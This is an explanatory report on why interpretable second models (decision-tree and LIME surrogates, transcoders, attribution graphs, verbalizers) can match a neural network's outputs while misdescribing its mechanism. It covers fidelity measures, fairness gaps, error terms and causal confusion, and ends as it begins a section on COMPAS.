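# Why explanations from a second model may not describe the original network

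## What is an explanation from a second model?

A neural network trained on the records of heart patients can tell sick patients from healthy ones, but it does so using a mass of numbers that no doctor can interpret. A researcher fits a decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions, to the network's outputs and finds that the two models nearly always agree. The doctor who receives the tree then assumes that the network uses the same rule as the tree.

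Researchers often explain a trained neural network, here called the *original network*, by building a *second model* that people can read more easily. The second model may be a tree, a linear formula, a simplified stand-in for some of the network's layers, or a language model that writes descriptions of the network's internal states. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that an explanation based on a stand-in first of all explains the stand-in, and holds for the original network only if the stand-in is faithful to it. The paper compares the stand-in to a model organism, the mouse or fly that biologists study in place of another animal.

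### Function and mechanism

The input to a neural network is a list of numbers, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, the brightness of pixels, or codes for words. These numbers pass through a series of layers, each made up of many units. A unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a non-linear function to the total. Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the outputs. A layer's *activation* is the vector of numbers its units produce for one input.

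Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a network small enough to check by hand. Two ReLU units compute the absolute value of a number:

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

For x = −3, the first unit outputs 0, the second outputs 3, and the sum is 3. Language models are far larger, but they contain the same sort of unit. Nearly all of them are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains. Attention layers carry information from one word position to another. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are made of these units, transform the information at each position. Every layer adds its result to a running vector that later layers take as input.

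One can describe such a system by its *function*, meaning which output goes with which input, or by its *mechanism*, the sequence of internal steps that leads from input to output. Olah illustrates the difference with sorting. Take the list 4, 1, 3, 2. Selection sort finds the smallest number, swaps it into first place and repeats this on the rest. After one step the list reads 1, 4, 3, 2. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half and then merges them. Just before the merge the list reads 1, 4, 2, 3. Both methods finish with 1, 2, 3, 4, and both sort every other list correctly too, so comparing inputs with outputs can't tell them apart. Changing the list partway through can reveal the difference. If someone replaces the last number in each of these intermediate lists with 0, selection sort finishes with 1, 0, 3, 4 and merge sort with 1, 2, 0, 4. Researchers call a deliberate change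 of this kind an *intervention*.

How a neural network computes its outputs matters more than which algorithm sorts a list, because nobody can test the network on every input. Barez and colleagues note that two models with the same input-output behaviour may compute in radically different ways, one using features that generalise and the other a brittle shortcut. An explanation that gets the mechanism right should help predict which model will fail when the data change, while one that only matches the model's outputs on the tested inputs may not.

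### Surrogates: imitating outputs from inputs

The oldest kind of second model, a *surrogate*, learns to reproduce the network's outputs from its inputs and ignores what happens inside the network. Researchers were already extracting rules from networks in the early 1990s, but most of their methods required a special architecture or training procedure. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) removed that requirement with TREPAN, an algorithm that uses the network only as an oracle, submitting inputs and receiving outputs.

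TREPAN begins by replacing the labels in the training data with the network's own verdicts. It then grows a tree from the root, always expanding the node where there is most agreement to gain. The score for a node *n* is

$$f(n) = \mathrm{reach}(n) \times (1 - \mathrm{fidelity}(n))$$

that is, the share of cases that arrive at the node, multiplied by the share of those cases on which tree and network still disagree. An ordinary tree-growing algorithm runs short of data near the bottom, where few training examples arrive. TREPAN makes up new cases that fit the answers given so far and queries the network about them, so that it considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing any question. The questions can take the form "do at least two of these three conditions hold?", which packs more into each node. Growth stops when almost all the cases at a node belong to one class, or when the tree reaches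 a size limit, which was 15 internal nodes in the experiments.

Craven and Shavlik tested the method on networks with a single layer of hidden units. The trees gave the same answer as their networks on 94.1% of test cases for heart disease, 95.9% for the voting records of members of Congress, 92.4% for stretches of DNA that code for proteins, and 85.7% for promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins. The trees had about 9 to 12 internal nodes on average. Craven and Shavlik wanted users to understand how a learning system "arrives at its decisions", but they measured only how often the tree's decisions matched the network's.

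A tree of this kind has to follow the network over the whole range of inputs. Two decades later Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, settled for less. Their method, LIME, explains one prediction at a time by imitating the model only in the neighbourhood of one input. It first rewrites the input as a row of ones and zeros, one for each word of a text or each patch of an image. It switches off random subsets of these, runs the original model on every altered version and records the outputs. Then it fits a linear formula with one weight per word or patch, in which versions close to the original input count for more. The formula *g* minimises

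$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here *f* is the original model, *z* an altered version of the input *x*, *z′* the row of ones and zeros that represents *z*, and π a weight that shrinks as *z* moves away from *x*. The last term, Ω, penalises complexity, in practice by capping the number of words or patches in the formula. The weights left in the formula are the explanation. If a model diagnoses a patient with flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

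Both methods only need to query the original model, so they work on classifiers of any design. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) lists surrogates among the common forms of post-hoc explanation, which are produced after training, and warns that such explanations can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin had already gone further in 2018 and argued for building readable models from the start.

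### Sparse replacements: from contents to computation

Other second models stand in for parts of the network's interior. They answer a practical problem: a single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts, so a list of active units tells a reader very little. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation *h* and rewrites it as a much longer list *z* in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry is a *feature*, which ideally stands for one concept. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activation from the features, and training minimises

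$$\|h - \hat{h}(z)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the error of the rebuilt activation. The second is a *sparsity penalty*, which adds an amount proportional to the strength of each active feature, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers find out what a feature stands for by looking at the text passages that activate it most. By mid-2024 they had applied the technique to models with billions of parameters.

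A *transcoder* has almost the same design and a different target. It reads the input *x* of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, took up an idea that others had proposed but not explored, and trained transcoders on three language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The loss is

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

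Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly a given input activates it, and a decoder vector, which the transcoder scales by that strength and adds to the output. Suppose a feature in an early layer feeds one in a later layer at the same word position. Its direct contribution is its activation, which varies with the input, multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. That dot product depends only on the weights, so researchers can draw part of a wiring diagram without running the model on any text.

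Dunefsky and colleagues used such a calculation to identify a feature in GPT-2, a small model, that responds to the endings of European surnames, mostly Polish ones. Replacing a network's MLPs with trained transcoders produces a *replacement model*. Cross-layer transcoders, whose features write to several later layers, extend the method to whole networks.

Olah thinks researchers underestimated how much changed when they moved from autoencoders to transcoders. An autoencoder supplies a vocabulary for describing an activation. A poor vocabulary makes the network's computation hard to follow, but he thinks it does not mislead. A transcoder provides a method for computing a layer's output from its input, and this method can differ from the network's own even when every feature is readable and the error is low. A wrong method may also produce different outputs from the network's on unfamiliar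 inputs, where people most need the explanation.

Olah is perhaps not critical enough of autoencoders. Barez and colleagues warn that a feature with a clear meaning may have no causal effect later in the network, so autoencoders can also mislead a reader who assumes that the features they list are causes. As Olah notes, transcoders have to produce the right vector after each layer, while a surrogate only has to match the network at the end. Selection sort and merge sort, for example, would probably have to become the same algorithm if they had to hold the same list after every step.

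### Verbalizers: describing activations in words

A *verbalizer* is a language model that describes another model's activations in words. Barez and colleagues describe two ways to build one. One, Patchscopes (2024), needs no extra training. Researchers copy an activation from one run of a model into a run on a different prompt and see how the model continues. If they copy the activation for "United Kingdom" into a prompt about largest cities and the model answers "London", the activation evidently carried information about the country.

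LatentQA trains the verbalizer for the job. An existing language model writes prompts together with questions and answers about them. One prompt asks for a reply with a touch of triumphant hubris; the matching answer states that the assistant conveys self-assured victory. The original network processes the prompt, researchers store an activation *h*, and the verbalizer learns to give the answer *a* when it receives *h* and the question *q*. In a formula, training minimises

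$$-\log p(a \mid h, q)$$

The reference answer describes what the prompt requested but does not record the steps the network took to process the prompt. In natural language autoencoders, a newer variety, the second model both substitutes for the original and produces the description.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

*Fidelity* is how closely the second model's outputs, or its reconstructed activations, match those of the original network. One second model can do better than another on outputs and worse on activations. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes replacement models made by keeping only some of an MLP's own units and adding a trained linear correction. Their next-word predictions were closer to the original's than those of transcoder-based replacements, but they reconstructed the activations substantially worse. So some of what the transcoders captured did not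 affect the model's behaviour.

An explanation is *faithful* if the parts and causal roles it names are those that produce the original network's output. This definition follows *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which requires a faithful interpretation to accurately represent the reasoning process behind a prediction. The paper distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In its example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge will act on it.

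None of the three training objectives contains a term for faithfulness. LIME's sum compares outputs, the transcoder's loss compares vectors, and the verbalizer's loss compares a text with a reference text. This is easy to overlook because researchers sometimes use "faithful" and "faithfulness" for what this report calls fidelity. Ribeiro and colleagues call an explanation "locally faithful" when it matches the model's behaviour near one input, and Dunefsky and colleagues label the squared error in their formula "faithfulness loss".

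Inferring faithfulness from fidelity requires a premise that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in the literature and named the Model Assumption. It holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Two models that carry out the same steps on the same input will give the same output, so a tree that disagrees with its network on some patient cannot be following the network's procedure for that patient. But defenders of a high-fidelity surrogate need the converse, that models with the same predictions reason in the same way. The sorting algorithms refute this, so high fidelity is weaker evidence for an explanation than low fidelity is against it.

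It is common for many models to perform almost equally well while relying on different features or structures. Vidal and Ferry describe this situation, which the statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect in 2001. Training a surrogate selects one of these models, and a good fit doesn't guarantee that the surrogate works like the network.

Any explanation simpler than the network leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input on which the two diverge. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore consider a yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness unproductive. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. That seems the right standard, provided that researchers find a way to measure the degree of faithfulness other than by fidelity.

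A second model can fail to fully describe the original network by missing some of its behaviour, as the heart-disease tree did on about one test case in seventeen. It can also assign different causal roles, for instance by correctly predicting a diagnosis from a symptom that the network never uses. And it can lose the network's organisation. For example, if a network adds numbers by one general operation, the second model might be a long table of separate sums that are all correct but don't show the general rule.

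## How much of the network's behaviour does the second model miss?

When a tree and its network disagree, how much this matters depends on which patients are involved and how far apart the two outputs are, and a single percentage doesn't show either of these.

### Four measures of fidelity

When the outputs are categories, researchers usually report *label agreement*, the share of cases on which both models give the same answer:

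$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=g(x_i)]$$

Here *f* is the original network, *g* the second model, and the bracket counts 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they differ. When the output is a number, such as a house price, the usual measure is *R-squared*:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-g(x))^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

A perfect imitation scores 1. A second model that always returns the network's average output scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

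Activations are vectors, so for them researchers add up the squared errors over all the entries. The *fraction of variance unexplained* is

$$\mathrm{FVU}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|^2}$$

where *h* is the true activation, *ĥ* the reconstruction and *h̄* the average activation. For a single number this is 1 minus R-squared. Some papers divide by the average squared length of *h* instead, as Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) do in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*. That gives a lower figure for the same error whenever the average activation is not zero, so percentages from different papers are not always comparable.

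A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. The *KL divergence* compares the original's probabilities *p* with the second model's probabilities *q*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The KL divergence between the two models' output distributions is zero only if the distributions are identical. Suppose the original network gives "Paris" 80% and "Lyon" 20%, while the second model gives them 60% and 40%. Both models rank "Paris" first, so label agreement is perfect, but the KL divergence is about 0.09 nats.

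### Small groups inside a good average

Suppose a tree agrees with its network on 95% of 10,000 patients overall, but on only 60% of a group of 500 of them. The two models then disagree on 200 patients in the group and on 300 of the other 9,500, where agreement is 96.8%. The group makes up 5% of the patients and accounts for 40% of the disagreements, yet it lowers overall agreement by less than two percentage points.

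For two in five members of this group, the tree gives the opposite of the network's answer, and a doctor who compares the two can discard the explanation. The other three in five are harder to judge, because two models that choose between "sick" and "healthy" will often agree by chance. As a rough model, suppose that for each patient the tree either tracks the network or amounts to a coin flip. Agreement of 60% then means that the tree tracks the network for 20% of the group and agrees by chance for another 40%. So when the two agree about a member of the group, the chance that the tree was tracking the network is only one in three, compared with 97% for a patient outside the group. Even when the tree tracks the network, it may reach the same answer in a different way.

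Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for such gaps in four real datasets. The tasks were to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, whether a law student passes the bar exam, whether a patient dies in intensive care and whether a defendant reoffends. For each task they trained a neural network and a logistic regression, a simpler model based on a weighted sum. They then explained both with LIME, with a related local method called SHAP, with a small decision tree and with a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input. They compared men with women in the income and intensive-care data, and racial groups in the other two. Their main measure was how far the worst-served group falls below the average:

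$$\Delta=\max_j\,(F-F_j)$$

where *F* is the fidelity over everyone and *F*ⱼ the fidelity for group *j*. For the neural networks, with label agreement as the measure of fidelity, the shortfalls in percentage points were:

| Task | LIME | GAM | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Income | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

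LIME's overall fidelity was above 84% throughout, so the average alone gave little sign of a 21-point gap. But the large gaps come mostly from one dataset, which has five groups of very uneven size. The gaps also shrank when the original model was a logistic regression, which is nearly linear and so easier for a linear formula to approximate. LIME's largest shortfall there was 2.0 points.

The group with the worst explanations can be the majority. In the income data, LIME's agreement with the network differed by 20.6 points between men and women, and the sex with lower agreement was 6.9 points below the average. Both figures can be correct only if that sex made up about two-thirds of the sample.

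SHAP showed no gaps when it used every input, because its contributions then add up to the original prediction by construction. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited SHAP to fewer inputs, and LIME's gaps grew as its formula got shorter. People prefer short explanations, so the gaps may be larger in practice than in the table.

Fidelity gaps can also make a discriminatory model look fair. A common measure of discrimination is the difference in how often a model gives two groups a favourable answer. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the surrogate's error in this measure equals the difference between its average errors for the two groups. Suppose a network approves loans for 70% of men and 50% of women, and a surrogate approves 65% of men and 60% of women. The surrogate is 5 points too low for men and 10 points too high for women, so it shows a gap of 5 points instead of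 20.

Balagopalan and colleagues tried to narrow the gaps by training the surrogates differently. For LIME, they gave extra weight to the examples that a first fit had got wrong. This narrowed the gaps for three of the four neural networks, but gaps of 1 to 2 points remained in some cases. For trees, they balanced the training data so that each group had the same number of examples. This didn't help consistently, and in one case it widened the gap.

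*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes a study of healthcare predictions in which LIME and SHAP also had significantly lower fidelity for minority patients. Explanations for these patients also changed more between similar cases. Less research has examined the causes of such gaps. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) investigated them for LIME because earlier studies had concentrated on the explanations themselves.

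### Surrogates that lose the network's advantage

The behaviour that the second model misses may also be what made the network worth using. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to the outputs of neural networks and called the resulting R-squared the *linearity score*. For a network that predicted medical insurance costs, the score was 0.92, which most readers would take for a good explanation. But when predicting the actual costs, the surrogate had an R-squared of only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear formula trained directly on the costs.

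No linear surrogate could have kept the network's advantage, because the ordinary formula is by definition the linear formula that best fits the costs in its training data. Any other linear formula can at most equal it there. The drop to 0.67 is harder to explain. If both formulas were exact least-squares fits to the same data, adding a linear correction to the network could raise its R-squared from 0.87 to about 0.98. Such a large gain seems implausible, so the surrogate was probably not the best linear fit to the network, or fitting and scoring used different data. The exact size of the shortfall therefore deserves less weight than its existence.

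A score of 0.92 is good if the surrogate is meant to explain the network rather than insurance costs, but the surrogate leaves out what the network learned that a simple formula missed. Someone who uses a network instead of a simple formula probably wants to know about that part.

Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of districts by income. The linearity score was about 0.65 both in that range and among the richest tenth, but fell to 0.29 among the poorest tenth. The surrogate predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle range, but more accurately among the richest tenth, because the network's error had nearly doubled there. The linearity score therefore did not show which of the two predicted prices more accurately.

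### Why surrogates fall short

Often the second model is too small. Evidence for this comes from *distillation*, in which engineers train a small "student" network to copy the outputs of a larger "teacher", usually to reduce computation. Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, found that student image classifiers disagreed much more with their teachers when the teachers were very large. They concluded that no setting of the student's weights came close to matching the largest teacher. A decision tree with a dozen questions has far less capacity than these students had.

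Another cause is a shortage of training examples for some kinds of input. Training does little to make a second model accurate on inputs that are rare in its data, and the model may behave arbitrarily on kinds of input it has never seen. Der and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations for single tokens. Its normalised error was 0.16 on such activations, but 0.36 on activations averaged over a whole turn of conversation. Another autoencoder, trained only on averages, had an error of 1.8 on single tokens, which is worse than the 1 it would have scored by outputting zeros. TREPAN's invented cases address this problem, but they help only if they resemble the inputs that people care about.

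Training can also fail when neither size nor data is obviously at fault. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton et al., 2021) reports that students' predictions can differ considerably from their teachers' even when the students have the capacity to match them perfectly, including when both have the same architecture. The paper examines whether this is a failure of optimisation, in which training does not find weights that match the teacher and the student differs from it even on the training data.

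In the same paper, adding artificial images to the training set made students agree more with their teacher but become less accurate on real test images. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) analyses this difference between agreement and accuracy mathematically, and argues that a student can move closer to its teacher without improving at the task. An engineer who wants a small, accurate model may welcome a student that disagrees with its teacher, but when the student is used to explain the teacher, every disagreement is an error, even if the student's answer is correct.

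### Errors that compound across layers

A replacement model can introduce errors at every layer it replaces and pass them on to later layers, whereas a surrogate can only go wrong once per input. Transcoders are trained on the original network's activations, but inside a replacement model, later transcoders receive activations that earlier ones have distorted.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) measured how much a second model misses, using a language model with 18 layers, 17 of which contain an MLP. Their largest cross-layer transcoder for this language model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token. Its normalised error in reconstructing the MLPs' outputs was about 11.5%. When it replaced all the MLPs at once, the model's most likely next token matched the original's in only 50% of test cases. The test was demanding because it used only tokens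 that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

Modest errors in each layer can add up to a large loss of accuracy. For example, if each of 17 layers had an independent 4% chance of spoiling the answer, the final answer would be right about half the time. Real errors are not independent and may partly cancel, so this is only an illustration.

Improving one measure of fidelity doesn't necessarily improve the others. In a joint review, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors from five organisations describe training GPT-2 transcoders further so that the whole replacement model would predict the same tokens as the original. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the fraction of variance unexplained stayed at about 0.23, and the share of the computation that the features accounted for fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. This share is a replacement score,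 which is meaningful only in a model corrected to match the original.

### Exact matches by means of error terms

A replacement model that gives the wrong answer half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model* for each prompt. They run the original network on the prompt, record what each MLP really produced, and subtract the transcoder's reconstruction:

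$$e_\ell=\mathrm{MLP}_\ell(x_\ell)-\hat{y}_\ell$$

This difference is the *error term* for layer ℓ. Ameisen and colleagues add it back as a constant. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, to their values from that run. The local replacement model then reproduces the original's activations and output exactly, but only for that prompt, because a different prompt would need different error terms. They compare this to approximating a curve by its tangent, which is exact at one point and moves away from the curve elsewhere.

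The result is an *attribution graph*, a diagram in which arrows run from the prompt's tokens through the active features to the output. A wider arrow means that one node has a larger direct effect on another. The error terms appear as *error nodes*, which have arrows going out but none coming in, so the graph doesn't explain how the errors arise from earlier steps in the computation.

Since the output now matches by construction, researchers need another way to tell how much the features explain. Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the effects and rescale the arrows so that those entering each node add up to 1. If *A* is the resulting table of arrow strengths, then

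$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots$$

gives the total strength of all paths, of any length, between each pair of nodes. The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the output that goes back to the prompt's tokens, as opposed to error nodes:

$$\text{replacement}=\sum_{s\,\in\,\text{tokens}} B_{\text{output},\,s}$$

The *completeness score* looks at one step at a time. It asks what share of each node's input comes from something other than an error node, and averages the answers, giving more weight to nodes with more influence *I* on the output:

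$$\text{completeness}=\frac{\sum_n I_n\,(1-\varepsilon_n)}{\sum_n I_n}$$

where ε is the share of a node's input that comes from error nodes.

In a simple chain, a token activates feature A, A activates feature B, and B influences the output. If A, B and the output each get 20% of their input from error nodes, completeness is 0.8, because every step is 80% explained. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, because only that share of the influence on the output can be traced back to the prompt. The gap between the two scores widens as the chain gets longer.

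Real graphs show the same pattern. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder. Separate transcoders for each layer, which tend to produce longer chains, gave almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a lower replacement score, 0.37. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) reached about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness on GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Their transcoders explained only 70 to 80% of the variance in the MLPs' outputs. Draye and colleagues also tried training directly for a high replacement score, but the results were unstable, so they kept minimising reconstruction error as a proxy.

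### What error terms can hide

If a transcoder output zero for every input, its error terms would equal the MLPs' entire outputs. The local replacement model, which includes those error terms, would still match the original model exactly, but the transcoder would explain nothing about the MLPs. An exact match on a prompt is therefore no evidence that the features have captured the computation.

In *Circuit-Diff* (September 2026), Friedman and Song came close to testing this. They used an editing method called MEMIT to overwrite a single fact in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example. They left the transcoder unchanged, so it had not been trained on the new computation, and compared attribution graphs from before and after the edit. Over 20 trials with one edit each, the replacement score on prompts about the edited fact fell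 by a median of about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about related, unedited facts.

Because the researchers recompute the error terms for the edited network, the new graph still leads to exactly the right output, "Rome". Checking only the output would therefore reveal no problem, and checking only completeness would reveal a small one. Friedman and Song think the error nodes absorbed what the transcoder could no longer model, but they acknowledge inferring this from two aggregate scores.

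Part of the difference comes from how the scores are calculated. If completeness fell from 0.95 to 0.89 at every step of a four-step chain, the replacement score would fall from about 0.81 to 0.63, a drop of nearly 0.2. The remaining 0.1 or so could mean that the edit did most damage on the paths that mattered most, which would be unsurprising. In either case, completeness is less sensitive than the replacement score, and a high value is weak evidence that the graph shows where an answer came from.

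In one case, Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malicious software in scrambled spelling, which the model refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace how the model had recognised the request. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) warn in *circuit-tracer* that graphs may miss important mechanisms when much of the influence starts in error nodes. A forum post, *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, goes further, arguing that unexplained error nodes defeat the purpose of looking for readable circuits.

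Error nodes at least show a reader where the explanation is incomplete, which LIME's formula and TREPAN's tree do not. Ameisen and colleagues also confirmed mechanisms by intervention despite the error nodes. Still, the scores leave some things out. Researchers usually prune a graph before they read it. In one example with default settings, pruning left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, and the simplified diagrams in papers contain even fewer nodes.

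The two scores also leave out attention. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. In the graph, the answer "B" traced back to a feature that was active on the correct option, but the graph did not show how the model identified that option as correct. That step depended on the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed, so a graph could score perfectly on both measures and still omit it.

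For the same reason, a high agreement figure means little unless the paper states whether error terms were present. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built replacement models for four sizes of the language model Qwen-3. They report that the most likely next token matched the original's on 97 to 99% of prompts, with a KL divergence below 0.003. They conclude that poor transcoders cannot explain why they found no circuits for extracting or recalling facts in the smallest model. The prompts followed fixed templates, which may explain why agreement was so much higher than the 50% in Ameisen and colleagues' test. But Mao and colleagues do not mention error terms when they define the two measures. If error terms were included, a near-perfect match was guaranteed, and the transcoders may have missed those circuits.

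## Can the second model predict the network from the wrong variables?

A second model can predict almost all of a network's behaviour from variables that the network ignores. If two inputs rise and fall together, either one will predict what the other causes, so fidelity on ordinary data can't show which of them the network uses.

### A good fit to an unused input

Take a network with two inputs that simply returns the first:

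$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$$

Each input has mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.95. A researcher who has records of x₂ only fits the linear surrogate g = bx₂. Its mean squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}[(x_1-bx_2)^2]=1-2(0.95)\,b+b^2$$

The error is smallest at b = 0.95, where it equals 1 − 0.95², or 0.0975. The network's output has variance 1, so R-squared is about 0.90.

By that measure the surrogate is good, but it is wrong about what each input does. If x₂ alone rises by one unit, the surrogate's output rises by 0.95 and the network's doesn't change. If x₁ alone rises by one unit, the network's output rises by 1 and the surrogate's doesn't change. New test data from the same population won't reveal the mistake, because the inputs are correlated there too. In a population where the two inputs were uncorrelated, the same surrogate would have an R-squared of −0.90.

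Giving the surrogate both inputs helps, though not always enough. With plenty of data, an ordinary linear fit would find the correct weights, 1 and 0, because no other pair fits perfectly. But many methods also penalise large weights. Suppose the surrogate g = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ minimises

$$\mathbb{E}[(f-g)^2]+\lambda\,(w_1^2+w_2^2)$$

With λ = 0.1, the second model's weights are 0.64 and 0.31. R-squared is now almost 0.99, yet about a third of the total weight is on an input that the network ignores.

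If the two inputs are identical throughout the data, even the unpenalised fit can't separate them. Every pair of weights that adds up to one reproduces the network without error, including 1 and 0, 0 and 1, and 5 and −4. A very small squared penalty gives each input a weight of one half, because the squares then add up to 0.5, compared with 1 for weights of 1 and 0. A penalty on absolute values, like the one in sparse autoencoders, is the same for every split with both weights between 0 and 1, so it doesn't favour any of them. If a formula has room for only one input, the choice between the two may depend only on the order of the columns. Only data in which the two inputs differ could show which one matters.

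### Causal confusion in imitation learning

Engineers who train robots and cars to imitate people call it *causal confusion* when a system predicts behaviour correctly from variables that do not cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by predicting a human driver's actions from camera images. If the images include the dashboard, they show a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A driver who is braking now will usually still be braking a moment later, so the light predicts the next action very well, and the network learns to brake when the light is on. It makes few errors on recordings of the human driver but drives badly on the road, because the light stays off until the car brakes. A network that can't see the dashboard drives well because it has to respond to what is in the road, such as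 a pedestrian.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) attributes the correlation to a hidden common cause, the hazard on the road, which makes the driver brake and turns on the light.

de Haan and colleagues tested the idea on simulated control tasks and video games by adding one item to what the imitator could see, the expert's previous action. More information ought to make imitation easier. Instead, the imitators needed many more demonstrations to perform as well, or never did. In the game Pong, the imitator with the extra item made smaller errors on held-out demonstrations and still scored lower when it played.

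They found the same pattern in a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game. An imitator given the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than one without them, with a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99 (lower is better). But it drove only about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, although the collision counts varied a lot.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) mentions earlier work that attributed the problem to covariate shift rather than causal confusion. In covariate shift, the imitator's own actions lead it into situations unlike those in its training data. The paper treats the problem as a persistent risk of imitation learning under either diagnosis. It gives the example of a driving system that receives the car's speed and learns that a stopped car stays stopped. It also describes a shortcut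 that no amount of data removes, because copying an input is the exact solution to the imitation problem, as with the two identical inputs above. For a surrogate, the choice between the two diagnoses matters little because the explanation names the wrong variable in either case.

### Where the analogy with a surrogate fails

A surrogate is trained to imitate a network, so it can rely on any input that is correlated with the one the network actually uses. When a driving model trained by imitation makes this mistake, it has collisions that reveal the problem. A surrogate doesn't act on the world, so it can go on agreeing with the network for years with nothing to warn the people who read its explanations.

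In another respect the surrogate has an advantage, because researchers can query the original network on inputs they choose. De Haan and colleagues note that setting the brake light on or off and watching the expert would clearly show whether the light causes braking. Repeating this test with a human driver and a real pedestrian would be unsafe, but a network can process any number of altered images.

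Their own remedy asks the expert only a few questions. With *n* inputs there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, so they trained a single network to imitate the expert with any subset of inputs hidden. They then asked the expert what to do in the situations where the network's actions varied most depending on which inputs were hidden. On two simulated control tasks, this identified the true causes after a few queries. DAgger, a standard method that asks the expert about whatever situations the imitator gets into, needed hundreds of queries for similar results on one task and tens of thousands on the other. On the video games, asking the expert didn't work, so they had to let the network play with different inputs hidden and compare the scores.

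If the network returns x₁, a single query would be enough to expose a surrogate that uses x₂ instead, because changing x₂ alone leaves the network's output the same. LIME alters the inputs at random, which breaks the correlation between them, so it would give x₁ all the weight. TREPAN's invented cases can help in the same way. A surrogate fitted only to recorded outputs could still rely on x₂, because the two inputs remain correlated in the recorded data.

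Queries help only if researchers know which variables to change. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled the inputs of one task so that each mixed a real cause with an irrelevant variable, their remedy worked less well. In an image, a brake light is a patch of pixels, and researchers have to think of changing the whole patch together. They also need access to the model, which its owner may refuse.

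### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a score that many US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Northpointe (now equivant), which sells it, kept the formula secret, so outsiders could only study records of past scores. COMPAS is a statistical formula rather than a neural network, but explaining it from outside raises the same problem.

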